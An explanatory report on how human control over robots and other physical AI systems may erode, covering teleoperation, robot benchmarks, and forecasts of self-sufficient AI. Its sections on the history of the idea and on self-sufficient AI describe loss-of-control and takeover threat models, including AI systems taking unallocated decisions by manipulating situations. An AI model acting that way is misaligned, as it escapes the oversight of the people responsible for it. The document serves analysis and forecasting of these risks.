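# Gradual loss of human control as AI systems in physical roles improve

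## What is the argument that human control of physical AI systems is temporary?

As AI systems get better at physical work, such as driving, assembly, building, repair or fighting, people may gradually lose control of them, steering, supervising and overruling them less and less. People direct most of the robots, vehicles and drones that do such work today, partly because people are still better at some of it and partly because the machines cannot yet operate without human help. Writers since at least 1863 have argued that neither reason will last, and that control which depends on them will weaken. Critics answer that machines will always need some human help, or that people keep control of far superior machines simply by owning them.

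Warehouses already contain a small version of this arrangement. Symbotic, a company that builds automated warehouses, runs mobile robots that carry cases of goods through a storage structure at 20 miles per hour or more. According to the company's own undated account, *Teleoperations*, a robot that meets a spill, an open flap or a misaligned case can usually recover by itself. When it cannot, an operator (the person who steers, supervises or can overrule a machine at work) replays the failed attempt through the robot's cameras, then guides the robot along ten axes of motion until the case is on the shelf or in the payload bay. Controlling a machine's movements from a distance like this is called teleoperation, and the operator may be in another building. Symbotic says operators can now fix nearly 90% of these stalls remotely. For the rest, someone has to shut down a small section of the system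 and walk in.

When an operator can fix a stalled robot from a desk, using the robot's own machinery, the machinery was good enough and the robot usually failed to decide correctly how to use it. This is a gap in judgement, the margin by which people decide better than the machine what should be done in a task. If someone has to go to the robot in person, the stall usually reveals a gap in bodily work, which is physical work that people can do and machines cannot yet do at an acceptable cost. Symbotic is trying to narrow the gap in judgement by having staff look for patterns in the operators' interventions, so that they can program the robots to recover alone more often.

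### Levels of direction

A human-directed arrangement is any set-up in which people decide what machines do, however near or far they are from the machines.

Steering is the closest form of human control. Communications of the ACM described a centre in Singapore where 14 remote operators working for the company Cognicept waited for alerts from robots in trouble, then took control and drove them out of it. Cognicept expected this to cut failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%.

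With remote assistance, the machine acts by itself and a distant person helps only in hard cases, usually without touching the controls. Plus One Robotics makes vision software for robot arms that pick parcels. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, it sends a request to a remote worker called a crew chief. The company's paper *Human Centered Pick And Place Automation* explains that the crew chief looks at the same image as the robot and clicks on an item, and the arm does the rest. Driverless taxis show that remote assistance can be close to remote driving. Waymo's remote staff advise a stuck car on where to go next, whereas Tesla told a US senator that its operators may, as a last resort, drive the car themselves at up to ten miles per hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* (2026).

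People can also control a machine by approving individual actions. The machine proposes an action and waits for consent, as when a drone cannot fire until an officer agrees. The officer doesn't need to know how to fly the drone, but does need enough time and information to be able to refuse. An owner or a government can set the goals without doing any of this, by choosing which machines to buy, what to use them for and when to switch them off.

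Humans can end up making a much smaller share of the decisions while all of these arrangements stay formally in place, without anyone deciding to remove the human operator. Figures from Plus One Robotics show roughly how. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* (2024) that an intervention takes about six seconds and that each arm has to make 25 or more picks a minute. In the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, an operator reports controlling 20 or more robots at once. Twenty arms at that pace make 500 picks a minute, and one person can answer at most ten requests in that time, so no more than one pick in 50 can need help. If only one in 500 needed help, the same person could cover 200 arms. Nieves does not expect the six seconds to get much shorter, so the gains have to come from fewer requests, and the company trains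 its next model on a selection of past interventions.

### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. People direct machines in physical roles partly because people judge better than the machines in some of the work, and partly because the machines need people to do some of it.
2. Both of these advantages are shrinking.
3. Once an advantage has gone, keeping the person in place costs performance, through slower action, extra wages or worse decisions.
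4. Firms, armed forces and states that drop the person therefore gain on those that do not.
5. So human direction that rested on the advantage does not last.

Whether people have these advantages now, and whether the advantages are shrinking, are empirical questions that can be checked job by job. The claim that a redundant person lowers performance is also empirical, but testing it requires measuring people and machines working together, not just machines working alone. The claim about competitors concerns incentives, and it assumes that rivals are free to remove the person and that they compete on performance. Even if the earlier claims were true, a law requiring a driver in the cab would prevent rivals from removing the person, as would customers who insist on a human surgeon.

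The conclusion is also limited to direction "that rested on the advantage". A forklift driver controls the forklift because they are good at driving it. The warehouse owner may be a terrible driver but still controls the forklift because they legally own it. So the argument applies quite directly to steering, remote assistance and approval, but it needs extra premises to apply to owners and governments. Most of the serious disagreement is about those premises.

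People also disagree over whether the human advantage will ever shrink to nothing. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind calls this shrinking "task encroachment" and considers its limit, where machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. Nieves thinks a warehouse will never reach that point. He told Robotics 24/7 that a system trained on every item in the building would run by itself for "about two days", until a new package arrived or an old product turned up in promotional wrapping. Nieves sells human supervision, so he has a commercial interest in this view. His argument also applies best to a system that has learnt a fixed catalogue, and much less to one that could handle an unfamiliar box as a new employee does.

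His other example, a burst parcel, is harder to dismiss. A robot might put the loose items on the conveyor one by one, which looks diligent but jams a sorting line built for whole parcels. Plus One therefore excludes some interventions from its training data so that the model does not learn the wrong lesson from them. Judgement includes knowing what the rest of the building needs, and a high success rate at picking does not show that a machine has that judgement.

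The economist Patrick Francois, writing in *Comment*, expects people to be employed at many levels between high-level human decisions and the machines that carry them out, however productive the machines become. He may be right as long as people are better than machines at explaining what other people want. But interpreting someone's wishes is also a task, and if machines come to do it better, the same argument applies to it as to picking parcels.

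### Why the two gaps may close at different times

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known picture of the problem in 1997 under the heading *The Great Flood*, and published it the next year in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He imagined human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. He arranged them this way because people are strong in whatever mattered for survival over a long time and weak in things far removed from it. If this picture is right, machines should match people at planning a vehicle repair well before they match them at crawling under the vehicle to do it.

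A second reason has to do with manufacturing. Better judgement is software, so a company can copy it onto every suitable machine it already owns, but physical work requires motors, hands and batteries, each of which somebody has to build. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a related point in a 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She expects machines to take over AI research before they take over the physical production of chips, power plants and robots. She thinks the systems produced by automated research would learn to operate robots from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. The remaining task would mainly be to build enough machines and install them in enough places.

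Neither reason means that the physical gap and the gap in judgement close in the same order in every job. In parcel picking, the arm can already lift the parcel and the crew chief only makes a choice, so the physical gap has largely closed while some of the gap in judgement remains. Across the economy, the gap in judgement seems more likely to close first, which would leave people indispensable as workers when they were no longer the better planners.

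Cotra's post also supplies a way to measure how far a whole sector has gone. She asks what would happen to output if every person in it stopped work, and separately what would happen if all the machines disappeared. Write H for the share of output lost with the people and M for the share lost with the machines. In farming M is well over 90%, by her estimate, because without tractors and harvesters people would be back to medieval methods. H is still 100%. The combine harvester multiplies the yield enormously and, with nobody to run it, stands in the field. The two losses do not have to add up to 100%, since people and machines each make the other more productive. Her three thresholds are then:

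- adequacy, when H first falls below 100%, so that machines alone produce something, however badly;
- parity, when M first exceeds H, so that losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people;
- supremacy, when H falls below zero, so that removing the people would raise output.

Farming shows that a sector can be very highly mechanised without reaching even adequacy. Adequacy also requires both judgement and physical ability. A fleet of harvesters with flawless judgement about when to cut would still stop for good if only a person could replace a broken belt. Adequacy in everything AI systems need to keep running would be close to what Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, call self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could go on growing their own population if every human died.

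The thresholds show a difference between parity and supremacy that the five-step version hides. At parity, people still add to output, so a firm that fired all of them would fall behind. Performance alone gives a competitor reason to remove the last person from a sector only at supremacy, which AI has already reached in chess. Individual jobs can reach supremacy much sooner, so a sector that is far from it may still lose operators for years. The start of this process may also go unnoticed. Cotra, writing about AI research, points out that nobody would hand the work over when machines could only just do it, so AI could pass the adequacy threshold without anyone testing for it.

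### Where the idea comes from

The earliest of these texts, *Darwin Among the Machines*, already centred on machines' dependence on human hands. The English writer Samuel Butler sent it as a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He argued that people were creating their own successors, but were protected for the time being because machines relied on them for fuel, repair and above all reproduction. If humanity vanished, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals. Butler wrote that the making of new machines would always stay in human hands, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might come to reproduce after all, because "man's interest lies in that direction". This is an early version of the incentive step, in which people remove the dependence themselves because they benefit from doing so. He called the outcome "simply a question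 of time" but did not estimate how long it would take. The letter is at least half a joke (it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine), but it is still useful because it states so exactly how machines depend on people.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took Butler's fear seriously and added a concern about speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may lose effective control of a machine they could in principle stop at any time, because they react too slowly. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall too late for working brakes to help. To control a machine, people need to follow what it is doing well enough to know when to switch it off. Wiener cited checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He did not think machines were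 better than brains overall. He expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was superior, but added that this level "may shift upwards and upwards", which describes fairly well an operator who moves from steering to assistance to approval.

Wiener also compared the machine to a clever Greek slave who in practice runs the life of a less intelligent Roman master, because he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The comparison assumes that the machine, like the slave, has purposes of its own. The five-step argument does not need this assumption, because a machine without purposes of its own can still replace a human operator.

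In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec predicted that robots would make more autonomous decisions as their competence grew and would slowly acquire a will of their own. He also expected them to become indispensable, because human minds evolved for a stone-age life and already rely on outside help to run a complex society. This dependence would make robots harder to switch off even if they never acquired a will. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he predicted that machines would surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years. He expected the first of four robot generations, with general-purpose perception, manipulation and mobility, between 2000 and 2010, but that decade ended without such a machine in ordinary use.

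In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument about the whole economy. He wrote that direct human control gets harder as machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. He asked readers to imagine some minority of 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, which would be a thousand workers for each manager even if everyone alive took part. He argued that the AI systems people leave alone will then outnumber and outperform those they manage closely. In this version, human control declines without anyone dismissing a supervisor, because the supervised part of the economy grows more slowly than the rest. Christiano called this the most speculative of his three predictions, and also the one that regulation or other coordination was most likely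 to prevent.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is the most explicit statement of the argument that human control is temporary. Katja Grace wrote it with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, as one entry in a collection of arguments that AI threatens humanity's future. It starts from the car, where human control "may soon become disadvantageous and rare", and suggests that the pattern may spread to every use of human judgement. In this argument, AI systems become much more competent at making decisions, so people allocate most decisions to them. The systems also take decisions that nobody allocated, because their competence lets them manipulate situations. People then lose control of the future, which goes badly by human standards. The paper adds that the systems could be superior in quality of thought, cost or speed. A machine that drives slightly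 worse than a person at a tenth of the price can still displace the driver, so an operator's position may weaken before the machine's judgement is as good as a person's.

Grace's version is broader than the five steps. It covers all decisions, in offices as well as on roads, including those that machines make without being asked, and it ends with a judgment about the future as a whole. This makes it more open to the objection, which AI Impacts prints beside it, that owning vastly superior software does not generally seem to disempower people. The five steps can survive that objection because they leave open what happens to the owner. They require only that employers and commanders at some point find the operator no longer worth the delay and the wages.

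## How far behind people are robots today?

In warehouses laid out to suit them, some robots already pick goods at close to human speed and fail less than once in a hundred tries. In September 2026, a humanoid robot working in unfamiliar homes finished just over half of its chores. The size of the gap therefore depends on the measure. Four measures matter most: how often a robot completes a whole task, how fast it works, how long it runs without breaking down or calling for help, and how well it copes with places and objects that were not in its training.

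### Why one good score says little about the others

Suppose a task has ten steps and a robot gets each step right 98% of the time. If a single failure ruins the task and failures are independent, the robot completes about 82% of its attempts (0.98¹⁰). With a hundred steps, it completes about 13%. To finish the ten-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

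If the robot can notice a mistake and retry each step once, with the same 98% chance of success, its success rate on the ten-step task rises to 99.6%. Recovering from mistakes may help more than making slightly fewer of them, at least when the mistake can be undone, as with a dropped towel but not a dropped egg.

This arithmetic is also a reason to be careful with videos of robots. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a humanoid from the Californian company Figure unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took. A robot with 98% success per action and no retries would complete all 61 about 29% of the time, so its makers could expect one successful take within three or four tries.

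Scores that give partial credit can also make robots look more capable than they are. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, reported that its robots averaged 72% "task progress" on a set of household challenges but finished the whole task only 52% of the time.

Short trials reveal very little about endurance. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes a research system from Stanford and Simon Fraser University in which a humanoid copied an operator's movements well, but its motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before a 10-minute rest, according to an analyst the newsletter cites. Other faults take much longer to appear. At Agility Robotics, a few humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, a fault that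 no test of their success at picking up boxes would have found. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose.

Robot trials are also expensive, so researchers increasingly compare models in tournaments such as RoboArena. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from It Can Think, recommends tournaments because they need fewer trials. A tournament rating shows which of two models is better, but not how far either is from a person.

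### Where robots can work alone

The broadest comparison across all four scales comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain, in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape and reviewed the evidence on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to adapt. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today, since those follow a script or a remote operator. They then put each task in one of five stages:

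| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
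| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

The tasks near the bottom of the table are not always the ones people find easiest. Inspecting a pipe 50 metres under the sea was already a commercial service when no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. Rivière and Denain explain this by how precise a robot must be in each task. A robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, so what a robot learns in simulation carries over better to the real world.

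Speed was not the main obstacle. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do nearly seven hours of human work in that time, which is close to a full shift. At a tenth, it would do only two hours' worth, so it would make sense in a factory only if it were very cheap. In a home, the owner may not mind a robot taking 30 minutes over the laundry while they are out.

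The main obstacle was transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations showed a robot that engineers had tuned for one task in one setting. That is acceptable in a warehouse, where the owner controls the shelves and lighting, but a household would have to retrain its robot after buying new pans. Even in a factory, a robot that can do only one task competes with conventional automation, which is usually better at it. A robot without transfer is therefore suited only to the few jobs that are too varied for a scripted machine but not so varied that its training stops helping.

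Rivière and Denain had to rely heavily on companies' own demonstrations, some sped up by varying amounts, so their estimates of speed are rough. Their classification is also eight months old, and the main new evidence since then concerns transfer.

### Factories, laundries and warehouses

Robots come closest to matching people in jobs that hardly vary. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks goods, works at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes faster than people do. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in such warehouse work at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan still has to call a person when it can't handle an item, and Stretch needs an employee to bring it to the right container. Even at 99.9% reliability, an arm making 25 picks a minute, the pace that Plus One Robotics quotes for its sites, would fail once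 every 40 minutes on average.

CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims human speed and 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. If accurate, this is impressive, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of endurance. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. The company put the robot's speed at roughly 60% of a person's. But the robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so the comparison implies that a person needs about a minute, and most people would be much faster unless the fold was elaborate. In commercial laundries, DYNA's robots later folded over 200,000 towels in three months, with 99% passing a quality check.

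Other industrial results are worse. In an hour-long uncut film, a Figure humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take around 40 seconds to move one box from a shelf to a chute in a pharmaceutical warehouse. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. The company also had to train the robot on each new product, which it said takes only five minutes.

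BMW's pilot with Figure's earlier robot, the Figure 02, lasted longer than most. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours at a plant in South Carolina, or about one every 50 seconds. The assembly line may have partly set that pace, so it doesn't show how the robot compares with a worker. BMW also put up extra barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage, so some of the robot's performance came from changes to the building.

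Most of these production figures come from the companies that make or use the robots, and those companies rarely say how much human help the robots needed. One customer of Physical Intelligence praised its newer model for causing "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", which suggests that people were still intervening often enough to get tired.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its latest humanoid, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had never collected data. The robot was asked to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and it completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. The previous model, Helix 02, had once run a logistics operation for 200 hours by itself, but it relied on data from the places where it would work.

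Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set the scoring rules in advance and gave no partial credit. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The robot had up to three minutes to fold each towel, and the four corners had to meet within an inch. To tidy a living room, it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. Figure used one version of the model per task and did not adjust it between homes.

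NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026) gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. By the earlier arithmetic, 40% for a whole room of 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, if the robot had an equal and independent chance with each. A parent watching it put toys away might think it was nearly perfect, but would still find something on the floor most evenings.

Figure also tried to isolate the reason for the improvement by training two models on the same examples of the three chores, with the same architecture and settings. One started from random values and succeeded in 9% of trials. The other was first trained on Index, Figure's collection of more than 16 million videos of people doing ordinary activities, and succeeded in 56%. Physical Intelligence had reported something similar the year before, when a model without broad robot training completed none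 of its household challenges. The two companies used different methods, and both found that broad training on physical behaviour helped with specific chores, which is good evidence that transfer can improve with more data.

According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, Helix 2.5 used half as much task-specific data as Helix 02, but its success rate in these 30 homes matched what Helix 02 had achieved at a single site it had trained in. This is probably the most important result for the overall gap between robots and people, because it suggests that Figure's robots now lose much less performance in an unfamiliar home than they did before.

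The test still covered only three chores, all of which the robot had practised elsewhere, so it measured transfer to new homes and objects, not to new tasks. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), says the company rented the homes, which may have made them less cluttered than homes where families live. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody has independently reviewed the numbers. Some competitors say the system does not generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Figure does not claim to have solved general humanoid robotics.

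The robot was also slow. In one of Figure's videos, it folded four towels almost without error but took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Holson's challenges

Robotics companies usually choose their own tests. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks open to everyone, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. In about three months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them by Scientific American's count, or ten by Understanding AI's.

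In January 2026 Holson wrote that this was about a year and three months faster than he had expected. His follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, lists what nobody had yet claimed from the first round:

- entering through a self-closing push door with a lever handle
- hanging up a men's dress shirt
- peeling an orange without a tool
- using a key dropped into one hand, without help from the other.

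Physical Intelligence blamed its hardware for two of these failures. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel the orange without a tool.

A task counts as done in Holson's contest when someone sends him a video of a robot doing it, and the robot may take up to ten times as long as a person. The contest therefore tests whether robots can do a task at all, and provides almost no evidence of how reliably they do it. Physical Intelligence's robots took 4 to 10 times longer than a person on almost all the tasks, and needed new training for each one. For the sock task, staff guided a robot through 176 successful examples, which produced around eight hours of data.

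Holson's second, harder list includes catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback, carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, and putting on a duvet cover. He described the robots of January 2026 as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 new tasks.

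Making a bed is also on this list, but Figure's 67% does not show whether a robot could pass Holson's test. Holson requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows, while Figure's rules covered only the comforter and pillows. But Holson needs to see only one success, whereas Figure had to report every failure across 30 homes. A robot could therefore pass either test without passing the other.

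### The case for a slow catch-up

Understanding AI's article argues that robots will need many years, and maybe decades, to overcome the remaining obstacles. It begins with the difference between moving around and handling objects. Humanoids can now do backflips, and one recently ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's record, but one robotics executive noted that in those feats "the floor doesn't do anything". By contrast, a bag of chips, a pillow and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up.

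Robots also struggle with long tasks. The best demonstrations last minutes, while people rebuild engines and fit kitchens over many hours. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done by compressing its observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI systems to do the long-range planning, so that robot models need to handle only five to ten minutes at a time. According to the article, planning and physical work probably can't be separated so cleanly, since people often change the plan when they discover something with their hands.

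Robots also usually take years to go from a working demonstration to a dependable product. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology make it into a deployed robot less than ten years after its first lab demonstration. Driverless cars took roughly ten years to go from impressive tests to service in a few cities.

Better AI models would weaken some of these arguments more than others. Agility's cable would have come loose whatever model was controlling the leg, so better software does little to address that kind of failure. The argument about unfamiliar tasks is more vulnerable. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon claimed the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, considers the problem of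 new backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company, but said it remains difficult for a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip to handle one with buckles.

If a robot could learn the buckles from one demonstration, preparing it for a particular job would be cheaper. That would change much of the economics, because the price of the robot has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work, and much of the rest goes on this preparation.

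## When might machines match people at physical work?

Ajeya Cotra thinks that by early 2036 AI systems will more likely than not be able to run their whole supply chain, from quartz mines to power plants, without people. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives this less than a 10% chance even by 2046. Both think today's humanoid robots are not much use, but they disagree about which of the robots' weaknesses will take a long time to overcome.

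### Why the gap should shrink at all

Robot software has started to improve the way language models did. In the last decade, adapting a broadly trained language model to a task became better than training a new model from scratch. Rivière and Denain see early signs of the same shift in robots that handle objects. Their strongest evidence is that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a broadly trained model. This mainly shows what the companies believe, but Figure's comparison of models with and without broad training also supports their view. If the shift is real, each new task should cost less to add than the last.

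Language models learnt from text that was already on the internet, but no comparable store of hand movements existed. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that the speed of future advances depends partly on the supply of high-quality training data. One way to produce such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts a model until it produces nearly the same commands from the same images and joint positions, which roboticists call imitation learning.

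When the model is good enough, it takes over and the operator steps in only where it fails. Recordings of these corrections are especially useful for training. A model that has seen only smooth demonstrations may drift slightly off course, reach a position that no demonstration covered, and make a bigger mistake. The model can learn from the operator's correction how to recover from that position. Operators who do their job well therefore also produce training data for the software that may replace them.

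Demonstrations are fairly quick to record. Physical Intelligence needed only about eight hours of them for the sock task, and at that rate four people could record examples of a thousand tasks in a year. Most of the effort goes into covering all the variation within each task, and then into making a robot that usually succeeds do so nearly always.

Investors are funding both. Techstrong (2026) reports that American humanoid companies are attracting billions of dollars, and that carmakers and logistics firms have begun to collect the physical data needed for the next generation. Some customers will buy humanoids mainly to collect this data. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue report* lists robot training and data collection among four uses in which analysts expect significant growth through 2035. But funding doesn't guarantee success, and Techstrong concludes that the industry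 is "scaling bodies faster than it is proving autonomous labor".

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a new milestone because she found it unproductive to argue about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep copying itself with the chips, factories, power stations and robots it already had, indefinitely or at least until it reached hard physical limits.

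Cotra describes what this would take. Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power grid, their chips and the buildings that house them. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient. After that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would need new science to find substitutes for scarce materials and to survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

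Being able to do the work is not enough to pass the test. If AI systems could run power plants but people still ran all of them, the AI population might fail. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip factories to automate themselves as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

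In some ways the standard is lower than matching people. A chip factory could run at a fraction of today's output, as long as the machine population kept growing. Robots also wouldn't need to nurse patients or cut hair.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In her Planned Obsolescence post about adequacy, parity and supremacy, she roughly expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research in the next couple of years (and would not be shocked if it already had), parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. That takes about five years and leaves about five more for the mines, factories and robots. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on AI systems taking over AI research around 2030 and then learning physical skills quickly. Readers who doubt that are unlikely to reach her date by extrapolating from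 today's robots.

Cotra's view is not the most extreme. She told 80,000 Hours that when the moderator of a panel in New York asked who thought AI would more likely than not do "everything humans can do" by 2030, seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but she did not.

Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens, which leaves 30–40% for dates after about 2076. He bases this on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee guesses that reliability, repairs, human maintenance and thin margins held them back, and he doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough.

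### Are the minds or the bodies holding robots back?

Lee had already written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Cotra pressed him on this, since she thinks poor software is the main reason humanoids do little useful work today. If she is right, thousands of humanoids could be put to useful work once their software improved.

Lee answered that robot bodies aren't good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely, and can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who interviewed the pair for the magazine Asterisk, summarised a related argument from Rodney Brooks. Human touch is so complicated, on this view, that robots don't yet have the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity, so engineers can't train a model on them, however much computing power they have. Collier also gave the usual reply,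 that a machine can sense differently. Driverless cars make up for inferior cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

Teleoperation can help settle this one task at a time, just as Symbotic's remote fixes help show whether a stalled robot lacked judgement or adequate hardware. Physical Intelligence's hardware was good enough for the sock but not for the shirt sleeve. However, an operator who feels nothing through the controls has to work by sight, so the recordings contain no touch data for the model to learn from. Brooks's objection therefore matters much more for a job like starting a screw in a hidden hole than for sorting parcels.

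Forecasts of when robots will have good hands are vague but not hopeless. In *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a technology outlook, Geneva-based GESDA expects major breakthroughs in robot hardware to need another 15 years of research and development. In his yearly scorecard, published on the same blog as his essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks predicts that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!"). Brooks is one of the best-known sceptics about humanoids, yet part of his range falls within Cotra's ten years and all of it within Lee's twenty. A shortage of good hands can't by itself justify giving self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2046.

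Lee also raised the more basic question of whether machines can match living bodies. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Human hands may be similarly hard to match, because their cells repair themselves and steel and plastic don't. Cotra replied that AI might skip conventional robots. Very capable systems in a data centre could direct people and laboratory machines to produce small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepted that a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thought it could take decades. Here they disagree about how quickly superhuman intelligence could invent new technology, and evidence about present robots does little to settle that.

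### Durability and repair

Lee's most practical objection is that robots wear out. He said a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the growth in production if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once manufacturing scales up, but not that repairs decline in the same way. He argued that a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't economically viable.

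Rough arithmetic supports him. According to Fortune (2026), the parts in a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects this to fall below $17,000 by 2030. If a robot with $17,000 of parts lasted one week of 20-hour days, the parts would cost about $120 per hour of work. If it lasted a year at the same pace, they would cost just over $2 per hour. Making a robot last 50 times as long would therefore reduce the hourly cost far more than halving the price of its parts.

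Battery life is less of a problem. The consultancy Bain estimates that current humanoids run for about two hours on a charge and that running for a full eight-hour shift could be up to ten years away, according to R&D World. Owners can swap batteries or rotate robots in the meantime, which costs money but doesn't require new technology.

Cotra did not answer the point about repair directly. Her best reply is probably that repair is also a physical task. If robots could replace one another's elbow motors, frequent breakdowns would make an AI population more expensive to maintain but not dependent on people. Lee himself said an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week. At a larger scale, robots would also have to produce the spare parts, and he thinks a modern supply chain needs people in far too many places for robots to do that alone.

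### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked his opponents to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have never written it down.

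Cotra answered that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the worker who has it is profitable. Cotra added that if companies miss something, a generally capable system could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

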